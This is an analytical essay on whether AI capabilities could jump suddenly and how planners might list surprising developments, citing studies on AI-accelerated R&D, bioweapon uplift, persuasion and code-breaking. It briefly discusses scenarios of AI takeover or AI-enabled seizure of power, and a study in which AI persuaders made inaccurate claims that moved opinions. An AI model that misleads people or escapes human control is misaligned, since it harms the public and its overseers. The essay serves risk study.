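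*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI progress must add to research effort before that progress sustains itself. It measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmark tests into one score. Suppose one more point on the index raises research effort by a proportion x. The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by about the same proportion, because efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. Past models suggest that this gain in efficiency adds about 6.5x points to the index. Progress sustains itself if 6.5x is greater than 1, so each point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

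Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point actually raises engineers' productivity by around 9 percent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers little or no proven benefit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and the company's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

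An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added 19 percent, well above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the figure falls back to 9 percent under the same assumption. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

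The speed-up might also be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process comes to need a tenth as much computing power, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if it needed none, the total would fall only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI starts to help with the other process.

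### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March (Chan and colleagues). The company says Claude "leads" this work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In September, Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

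The two findings are compatible. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about a third faster.

A newer study suggests that progress has sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to information on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR used Anthropic's own benchmark index and found progress since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader range was 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty, and did not think growth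 in computing power explained it.

The index may exaggerate the improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic could also censor confidential material, and METR acknowledged that the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

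Even if the estimate is right, a pace that has doubled once may not keep rising. A company can benefit greatly from AI assistants while r stays below 1. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a reason to be cautious about any calculation based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, including the one by Cunningham and colleagues.

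In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of the company's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. The remaining bottlenecks might be in work such as writing code for the systems that run finished models, where the agents succeeded at only 25 percent of tasks, compared with 79 percent in monitoring training runs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that now run whole research projects, from idea to written paper, but finds it unclear whether self-improving systems make frontier research more efficient. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably getting close.

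### A missing component

Some people expect general intelligence to arrive in a jump. Researchers may already have most of the components and lack one, such as the ability to go on learning after training. Similarly, the builders of an engine with one gear missing could improve its other parts for years without visible result, and the engine would run only once somebody made the gear. Whoever found the missing component of general intelligence would benefit at once from all the earlier work, so a modest discovery could produce an enormous gain.

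Cunningham and colleagues describe one way capabilities might jump. An AI system that researchers are using to improve benchmark scores could come across an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Progress that had been confined to coding and mathematics might then spread quickly to other fields.

The engine analogy is flawed because frontier models already do a great deal of useful work, so the missing component would account for only part of what the improved system could do. Engineers also tend to find crude substitutes first. For example, a model that cannot learn from experience can still keep notes and read them later. Each substitute provides some of the gain early, which leaves less for the real discovery to add. This makes one dramatic discovery less likely, but it could still happen if no crude version of the component works.

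### Spare computing power

How much a new algorithm immediately adds to AI capabilities depends on whether existing chips can make use of it. Cunningham and colleagues compare two extreme possibilities. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the computing power for training, and C the resulting capability. In the usual model, C = A × T, so better algorithms always help. In the alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, so an algorithm better than the available computing power can support adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 100 to 200 doubles C in the first model but leaves it unchanged in the second.

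| Quality of algorithms (A) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

If the first model is right, the world's growing stock of chips could make the effects of every future discovery more abrupt. Cunningham and colleagues reject it as a description of progress so far, citing work by Hans Gundlach and others (2025). Gundlach's team estimated that algorithms for the main stage of training had become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Many improvements evidently need a lot of computing power to work well. The truth probably lies between the two models, in which case a new algorithm would help the owners of the largest computer clusters most, and a clever laboratory with little money would find it hard to overtake them.

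A cheaper way to get more from existing equipment is to draw out abilities that tests of a finished model missed. Shah and colleagues worry that someone outside the developer could discover a technique for doing this that works through ordinary access to the model. Users everywhere would suddenly have access to abilities that no one had tested for safety. Such a jump would require no new model or chips, so anyone watching only for those would miss it.

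### Reliability and "emergent" abilities

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
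| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement on each step can therefore take a model from almost always failing the whole task to completing it reliably. The calculation is too simple for real agents, which can notice and correct some of their mistakes. That makes long tasks possible at lower accuracy on each step, but the work still becomes worth delegating within a fairly narrow range of accuracy.

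The same arithmetic underlies a well-known dispute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. It reported many tasks on which models performed no better than chance until, beyond a certain size, scores rose sharply. The claim alarmed people worried about dangerous abilities, because it seemed to mean that tests on existing models would give no warning of what larger ones could do.

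Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the apparent jumps came from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, most of the suspected jumps appeared on multiple-choice questions or under scoring that accepted only an exact answer. Progress looked much smoother when the researchers gave credit for a nearly right answer, or for the probability the model had put on the right one. In the table, a model that improves from 80 to 90 percent accuracy per step halves its errors, but its score on ten-step tasks, where every step must be right, more than triples.

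Small tests exaggerate the effect. At 50 percent accuracy per step, a model would complete ten steps about once in a thousand attempts, so it would usually score zero on a test with 100 problems. Evaluators who let the model try many thousands of times could see the ability growing well before it became useful. Testing only five models across an enormous range of sizes can also make smooth progress look like a sudden jump. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) re-examined abilities that Wei's team had called emergent and, according to Shah and colleagues, predicted them accurately.

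That settled much of the scientific argument, but Shah and colleagues admit that a practical problem remains. People often care about the all-or-nothing result. A program either runs or doesn't, and there may be no obvious way to score a partial success. Researchers who choose a smoother measure after seeing the jump may also be benefiting from hindsight. Defenders of computer networks have the same problem, since a ten-step attack may do no damage after nine steps and a great deal after the tenth.

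### The case for continuity

Shah and colleagues first argue that a breakthrough on one problem rarely causes a jump in overall progress, because large research efforts divide a big goal into many smaller problems that thousands of people work on. If progress requires solving all of them, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can replace each other, total progress is the sum of many small contributions, and lucky years in one area tend to offset unlucky ones in another. They support this with the historical record compiled by AI Impacts, in which large discontinuities were rare.

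AI Impacts also has a page examining reasons to think that AI might differ from other technologies and advance discontinuously around the arrival of human-level AI. Shah and colleagues summarise Grace as finding those reasons uncompelling, though not decisively so. They use this work again to argue that specific proposals for future jumps are unlikely, so their historical and theoretical arguments rely partly on the same small group of researchers.

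The evidence from AI itself is more independent. David Owen (2024) predicted models' overall scores from their training compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points when he extrapolated to ten times as much compute. Another team used models with a twentieth of the compute to predict average performance across 17 tasks to within one point. Ruan's team found that a single factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as compute grew about 100,000-fold.

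Owen's result still leaves planners with a lot to prepare for, because a forecast of 50 percent could turn out to be 30 or 70. The computing power of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes only about 20 months. Owen also found that performance on individual tasks was much harder to predict than total performance.

Shah and colleagues looked for models that had gone from chance to more than 90 percent on an individual task in one step of scaling, and found only a few. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a task meant to trip up language models. Both gains came with a roughly tenfold or larger increase in computing power, and new models rarely use that much more than existing ones.

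They take thresholds more seriously than any other argument for jumps. For example, asking a model to reason step by step helps only once the model is large enough, but performance with this method then improves smoothly. They conclude that thresholds probably won't matter much, since other technologies have them too and still rarely jump. This seems too quick, because thresholds explain two of the clearest jumps in AI Impacts' list, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the intercontinental missile. Even if jumps are rare overall, they may be fairly likely for an ability with a known obstacle that is about to be overcome.

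Shah and colleagues can accept some surprises, provided that they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model that suddenly improves at one thing will usually lack some other skill that a harmful plan requires. This is reasonable for complicated plans, but it depends on what the model can already do. If it writes good code, uses computers well and lacks only the ability to find security flaws, a narrow improvement is enough to give it all the skills the plan requires. The assumption also applies only to the present way of building AI. Shah and colleagues would have to reconsider their plans if a radically different approach replaced it, and anyone planning for unlikely developments has to consider that possibility.

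### What indexes and benchmarks have recorded

Epoch AI's index supports the view that AI capabilities advance smoothly. Its highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch calculated that the score had grown by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Its figures from September 2026 put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So progress sped up once, around April 2024, and was steady after that.

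This steadiness is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled since October 2025. They could both be right, because Epoch tracks the best model from any company, while METR used Anthropic's own index. But if all the leading companies were speeding up that much, Epoch's index should have begun rising faster, unless it measures the kind of progress they are making poorly.

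Scores on individual benchmarks have risen far more abruptly. The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge but that are hard for AI models. On ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule behind patterns of coloured squares, the best score rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 84.6 percent in February 2026. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The best model scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. Under the same standard conditions, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September.

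Two things make these rises look steeper than the underlying progress. Designers choose tasks that current models fail, so every such test starts near zero and misses the earlier stages of improvement. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On the day Astra scored 62.7 percent, it scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own method of managing the information available to the model. Still, anyone who planned in May 2025 on AI being unable to solve these puzzles had nine months before that assumption became false.

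Skill at breaking into computers affects governments more directly than puzzle scores do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had substantially exceeded its previous trends in cyber capability. Anthropic had released its model only to selected organisations. Results from two companies make a fluke less likely, but two models are too few to distinguish a single jump from the start of a faster trend. The difference matters to anyone deciding how quickly to repair old software.

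Later reports don't settle whether AI capabilities advance smoothly or in jumps. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing. We can't tell whether that was a jump without knowing how many an earlier model could have found with the same time and money.

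A measure can also become unreliable at high levels of capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR usually uses a 50 percent success rate. Tadepalli notes that the time horizon on METR's software and research tasks has doubled every four to seven months. In May 2026, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Above that level, a sudden improvement and a modest one could produce similar estimates.

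Averaging also hides sudden changes in individual abilities. Suppose an index averages scores out of 100 for twenty abilities. If nineteen of them rise by 5 points in a year while the ability to break into computer networks goes from 10 to 90, the index rises by 8.75 points instead of 5, which just looks like a good year. Epoch's index is more complicated than a plain average, but it also combines many tests into one number. A bank whose security assumes that attackers need a skilled team would have to look at the network-intrusion score separately to learn that this assumption had failed.

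## Drawing up a list of developments that could cause surprise

Most plans rest on assumptions that nobody has written down. For example, a bank's security may depend on attackers needing a skilled team. The bank can watch for signs that this is changing, but only if somebody there has noticed the dependence. A planner can start by identifying such assumptions and looking for developments that would make them false, then work backwards from the disasters society could least withstand to developments that could cause them.

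### From assumptions to candidates

The deepest assumptions are hard to find because the people who hold them take them for facts. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest asking what an organisation has stopped questioning. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, give examples from science: that a paper takes longer to write than to read, and that trying ten thousand solutions to a hard problem costs too much. They think some assumptions of this kind no longer hold. The one about papers matters well beyond science. A planning authority that invites written objections to every new building relies on objections taking time to write, because its staff could not cope if each resident could produce fifty pages in a minute.

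The planner then asks what would disprove each assumption. "AI will stay unreliable" is too vague for any event to disprove, but a single tax office could disprove "no tax office will let AI settle a disputed return before 2030" by allowing it.

Assumptions about AI can be wrong in either direction. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists changes that might come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can. They include rapid progress in computing hardware as well as stagnation, and a rush towards AGI as well as a rush away from it. A finance ministry that expects AI to raise tax revenue should therefore count a long stall in AI progress as a possible surprise.

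The next step is to scan papers, patents and products for anything that bears on the assumptions. Langan Riekhof and Lin think these sources give ample early warning of new technologies, and that the hard part is working out which matter. A written list of assumptions helps, because the planner can ignore most news that threatens none of them. Kokotajlo also borrowed from existing lists, including Wikipedia's page on emerging technologies and the projects of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Borrowing is quick, but it mostly turns up developments that somebody has already imagined. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest using language models to generate more scenarios, which probably has the same weakness, since the models learned from what people had written.

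Scanning misses whatever a rival keeps secret, so specialists should also role-play the rival. In the exercise that Langan Riekhof and Lin describe, scientists and engineers try to reach a capability under the rival's actual constraints. For example, before January 2025 a team could have taken the chips that Chinese companies were able to get and asked how good a model they could build with them. That might have led them to the hardware-aware software behind DeepSeek's R1. The exercise fails when the players know too little about the rival and make the choices they would make in their own position, so the team needs both country experts and technical experts.

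Finally, the planner looks for technologies that could have a large effect in combination. The obvious candidates to combine with AI are other sciences. Generous and colleagues imagine an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 who had to predict three later achievements from the pace of progress at the time.

| Field | Earlier pace | Achievement with AI | When the earlier pace would have reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
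| Protein structure | Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent between 1994 and 2016 | Predictions nearly as good as laboratory measurements | The 2070s |
| Weather simulation | Computing speed doubled every 18 months | A model 45,000 times as fast as traditional methods | 2045 |
| New materials | About 2,500 new stable structures a year | Nearly 400,000 new stable compounds | After more than a century |

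Generous and colleagues chose three successes, so the table doesn't show how often AI produces such leaps. The weather estimate accounts only for faster hardware, although ordinary forecasting software improves too. The count of new compounds doesn't show how many are useful. Still, an analyst who had followed those three fields rather than AI would have had little reason to expect these advances.

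### Working backwards from disaster

A planner can also start with a loss that society could not withstand and ask what new ability would make it likely. The best-known example of this approach is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A drawn ball cannot be put back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one only by luck.

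Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

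He distinguishes four ways in which a civilisation could be vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for a few people with extreme motives | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive ability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
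| 2b | Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that its inventors miss | A physics experiment that sets off a reaction and destroys the planet |

The risk in Type 1 depends on the number of people able to cause mass destruction multiplied by the fraction of them who want to. If ten million people could each destroy a city and one in a million of them wanted to, ten cities would be at risk. If a single act could kill billions, far fewer people would need the ability for the danger to be as great.

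Hidden risks have precedents on a smaller scale. Before Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion.

The main objection to Bostrom is that his reasoning leads towards global surveillance. He argues that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance, including, for type 1 inventions, real-time surveillance of the whole world. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call his hypothesis the most dramatic sign so far of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead, namely "pervasive planetary surveillance" and the pre-emptive policing of individuals everywhere. The objection is strong, because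 a small group that captured such a system could use it to rule. But Bostrom says his argument cannot settle policy by itself, and a planner can use his four types to search for dangers without accepting his remedy.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković criticizes the urn metaphor for making invention look random, when technologies build on one another. He proposes that researchers map which technologies lead to which, so that they can identify the dangerous ones (the black balls) and avoid inventing them. He considers the objection that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to present knowledge, and replies that people have often wrongly declared things impossible. Those past errors are a reason to try mapping, but weak evidence that it would work. A good map would also help anyone who wanted to build the dangerous technologies.

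### Computing power, encryption and deterrence

These methods produce a long list when applied to AI. The table shows seven of the more important candidates, each with an assumption it would break and an indicator, which is an observable fact that would make it more likely.

| Development | Assumption it would break | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier ability needs far less computing power | Only a few companies and countries can build frontier models | An independent team matches a recent frontier model with a hundredth of the computing power |
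| Mathematics weakens common encryption | The codes are safe until large quantum computers exist | A new method beats all known ones on test numbers, and its lead grows with their size |
| AI designs a weapon or defence that upsets deterrence | Missile submarines will stay hard to find for decades | Detection ranges in sea trials start growing several times faster |
| AI helps people make biological weapons | Most people who want one lack the practical skill | Novices with AI complete a harmless test project far more often than novices without it |
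| AI becomes much more persuasive | Skilled persuaders are scarce, and opinions soon drift back | Repeated AI conversations change opinions, and most of the change lasts for months |
| A small group seizes power through AI | Rulers need the cooperation of many people, who can refuse | A police force or army lets AI carry out orders that no independent official can see or stop |
| Organisations adopt a known ability very fast | Institutions take years to rely on new technology | Many organisations drop human approval for the same kind of decision within months |

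*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also cites a roughly threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. At that rate, the computing power needed to train a model with a given ability falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. If a single discovery achieved the same fall in one year, progress would be about three years ahead of trend, and a model that had needed 100,000 chips to train would need 1,000. Export controls on chips would then do much less to limit who could build such a model.

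R1 is some evidence that engineers can do more with weaker chips than outsiders expect. But Cunningham and colleagues expect new algorithms to help the owners of the largest computer clusters most. The leading companies could also adopt the discovery, so a small laboratory might catch up with today's frontier models just as the leaders moved beyond them. That would reassure a company worried about its lead, but not a government worried about the misuse of models as capable as today's frontier models. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, treats the amount of computing needed for key abilities as an open question.

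The second candidate is a way to break codes that rely on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Langan Riekhof and Lin report that quantum computers are widely believed to be capable of breaking such codes eventually, and say that the timing would be a surprise if this happened in the next couple of years. A mathematical shortcut could be even harder to foresee, because whoever found it would not have to build a new kind of machine. It could also arrive before organisations had replaced the vulnerable encryption.

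Generous and colleagues explain why AI makes such a search more attractive. If six experts, each paid $20,000 a month, take a year to produce one promising idea for a factoring method, that idea costs $1.44 million. They estimate that AI can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars, or roughly 30 cents each. The AI search is better value even if each attempt has only about a five-millionth of the human idea's chance of success. This works because anyone can easily check a proposed method by running it on a number whose factors they already know.

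However, the calculation treats the attempts as independent. If they all depend on the same mistaken approach, a million attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Generous and colleagues cite AI's discovery of useful algorithms in other areas and its growing skill in mathematics, but they give no probability that AI will find a code-breaking method.

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Submarines provide this ability because they are hard to find. The United States expects to finish its first Columbia-class submarine in 2031 and to use the class until late in the century. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress. Before the last of the twelve planned submarines first deployed, detection science would already be fifty years beyond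 the level planners had expected at the end of that submarine's life. A nearly perfect missile defence or an untraceable form of attack could also upset deterrence.

The tenfold speed-up is only an assumption, and trials at sea take ships and time however fast an AI system works. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Generous and colleagues know of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they point out that a rival would keep one secret. They want the US national laboratories to search for such breakthroughs on a large scale. All three have ties to Los Alamos, one of those laboratories, and Pruet helped write both papers, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than it looks.

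### Help with biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes practical skill as well as written knowledge. A language model might help a beginner acquire that skill by answering questions and diagnosing mistakes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether it does. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

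Participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five in the other group (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on some lesser measures. In that group, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, against 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI making success less likely) to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight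 than the planned comparison.

The trial was too small for the success rates that occurred. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. So few participants finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

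The trial cannot show what later models would do. Its models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups found YouTube the most helpful resource. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but that might not help much if the main obstacle is manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. However, a real project would be harder in some ways, because it would also require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which participants did not have to do. Generous and colleagues see early signs that AI could help create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but they do not think it yet lets small groups threaten society's survival.

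### A sharp rise in persuasive power

In 2020 Kokotajlo described the technology for influencing people's beliefs as crude and weak compared with what one could imagine. His list included better persuasion tools, among them software that talks to people by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared such software with some very good human persuaders. In three experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic.

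| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they improved by only about a point, which could be chance.

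The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

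In a fourth experiment, participants talked to either an AI model or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new gifts. A campaign that used AI in the last week before an election might therefore gain much more than one that used it a year earlier. It would first have to get voters to talk to a stranger for 15 minutes, which the participants had agreed to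 do for pay.

Generous and colleagues cite another experiment, in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 percent of the time, and consider that more than enough to swing some elections. Hackenburg and colleagues are more cautious, because the number of people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. Their experiments ended in May 2026 and cannot show how persuasive later models will be. If the advantage comes from volume, gains in persuasiveness may level off, since people can read only so much. The study did not test spoken or repeated conversations, which might work differently.

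### Seizing power, and fast adoption

Troops can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak, delay or resign. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, censors and clerks, whoever controlled them would need far fewer willing helpers. MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously both the risk that AI itself takes over and the risk of a "human takeover" by whoever controls AI far beyond human ability. The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried about authoritarian governments using AI to watch their populations and suppress dissent. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a less visible route to power, in which the companies that own the most persuasive models decide which positions those models will argue for.

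A seizure of power through AI seems unlikely in the near future. The evidence so far is of separate abilities, such as surveillance and persuasion, which somebody would still have to combine and give control over real institutions. Armies and ministries also usually adopt new technology slowly.

But slow adoption is also an assumption. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that it took almost 70 years after Edison's light bulb for most American homes to have electric light. By contrast, about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models when Pruet and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, and ChatGPT had not existed four years earlier.

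Using a chatbot is very different from relying on it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared an organisation that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI may be at the stage electricity was at when factories used it only to replace their old central power source.

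A surprise would come if the obstacles suddenly disappeared. Suppose a regulator allowed AI to approve loans without human review, and within a year every bank in the country was using the same model to do so. Each bank would save money, but an error in the model could stop lending at all of them at once. This would be a mild version of Bostrom's type 2b, and it would require no new AI capability.

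### When progress itself speeds up

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a planner should expect many such developments close together. Humanity's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and they estimate that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are similar in size, total research effort would grow far faster than before, and they think a century of technological progress could then take less than a decade.

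One thought experiment compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years to show what such rapid change would mean. In this timeline, the United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

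If sudden jumps depend on the amount of progress and not on the calendar, a century of progress in ten years would raise the planning office's estimated chance of a large, robust discontinuity somewhere among its 20 trends from 18 percent to 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. This estimate has all the weaknesses of the original figure, and it assumes that every trend speeds up tenfold, which MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves do not expect.

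Their list of challenges is also broader than most. Besides new weapons and seizures of power, it covers the rights of digital beings, claims to resources in space, damage to society's ability to tell what is true, and the effects of sudden abundance. The last entry is "unknown unknowns". This entry is useful if it leads the planner to set aside some time and money for developments that nobody has named.

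### How lists go wrong

People listing possible surprises tend to focus on events like the most recent one. In 2014 the US security establishment faced criticism for failing to anticipate Russia's actions in Ukraine and the Islamic State's advance in Iraq. *Peering into America's Military Blind Spots* (2014), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that constant attention to the problem of the day creates blind spots for unlikely but extremely disruptive events. An AI list drawn up just after R1's release would probably have included many entries on cheap Chinese models. One way to check a list for this bias is to mark every entry that resembles a headline from the past two years and count the rest.

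Vivid threats also make it easy to overlook dull ones. Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb is easier to remember than a gradual loss of skill in a tax office. Ćirković suggests that the biggest threats may work through society, for example by distorting public debate, without any spectacular disaster.

Vividness may also distort estimates. Before the biology trial, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the novices with AI would complete the central tasks, about five times the actual share. They predicted 12 percent for the novices without AI, nearly twice the actual share, so they erred partly because they underestimated how hard the laboratory work is.

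A long list is likely to look impressive in hindsight because it has more chances to be right. Kokotajlo's list from June 2020 had some good entries, such as software that completes programmers' code and could multiply their productivity. But he deliberately erred on the side of inclusion, and the list also has asteroid mining and nanofactories. He called it a brainstorm and spent little time evaluating any particular entry, so its successes are weak evidence that brainstorming can identify what matters.

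Finally, planners can mistake hype for a breakthrough. In 1989 two chemists announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion at around room temperature. A working method would have transformed the economics of energy and overturned physicists' basic assumption that fusion requires extremely high temperatures. Other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result. Langan Riekhof and Lin say the scientific consensus after three decades is that cold fusion mainly showed the dangers of bypassing peer review.

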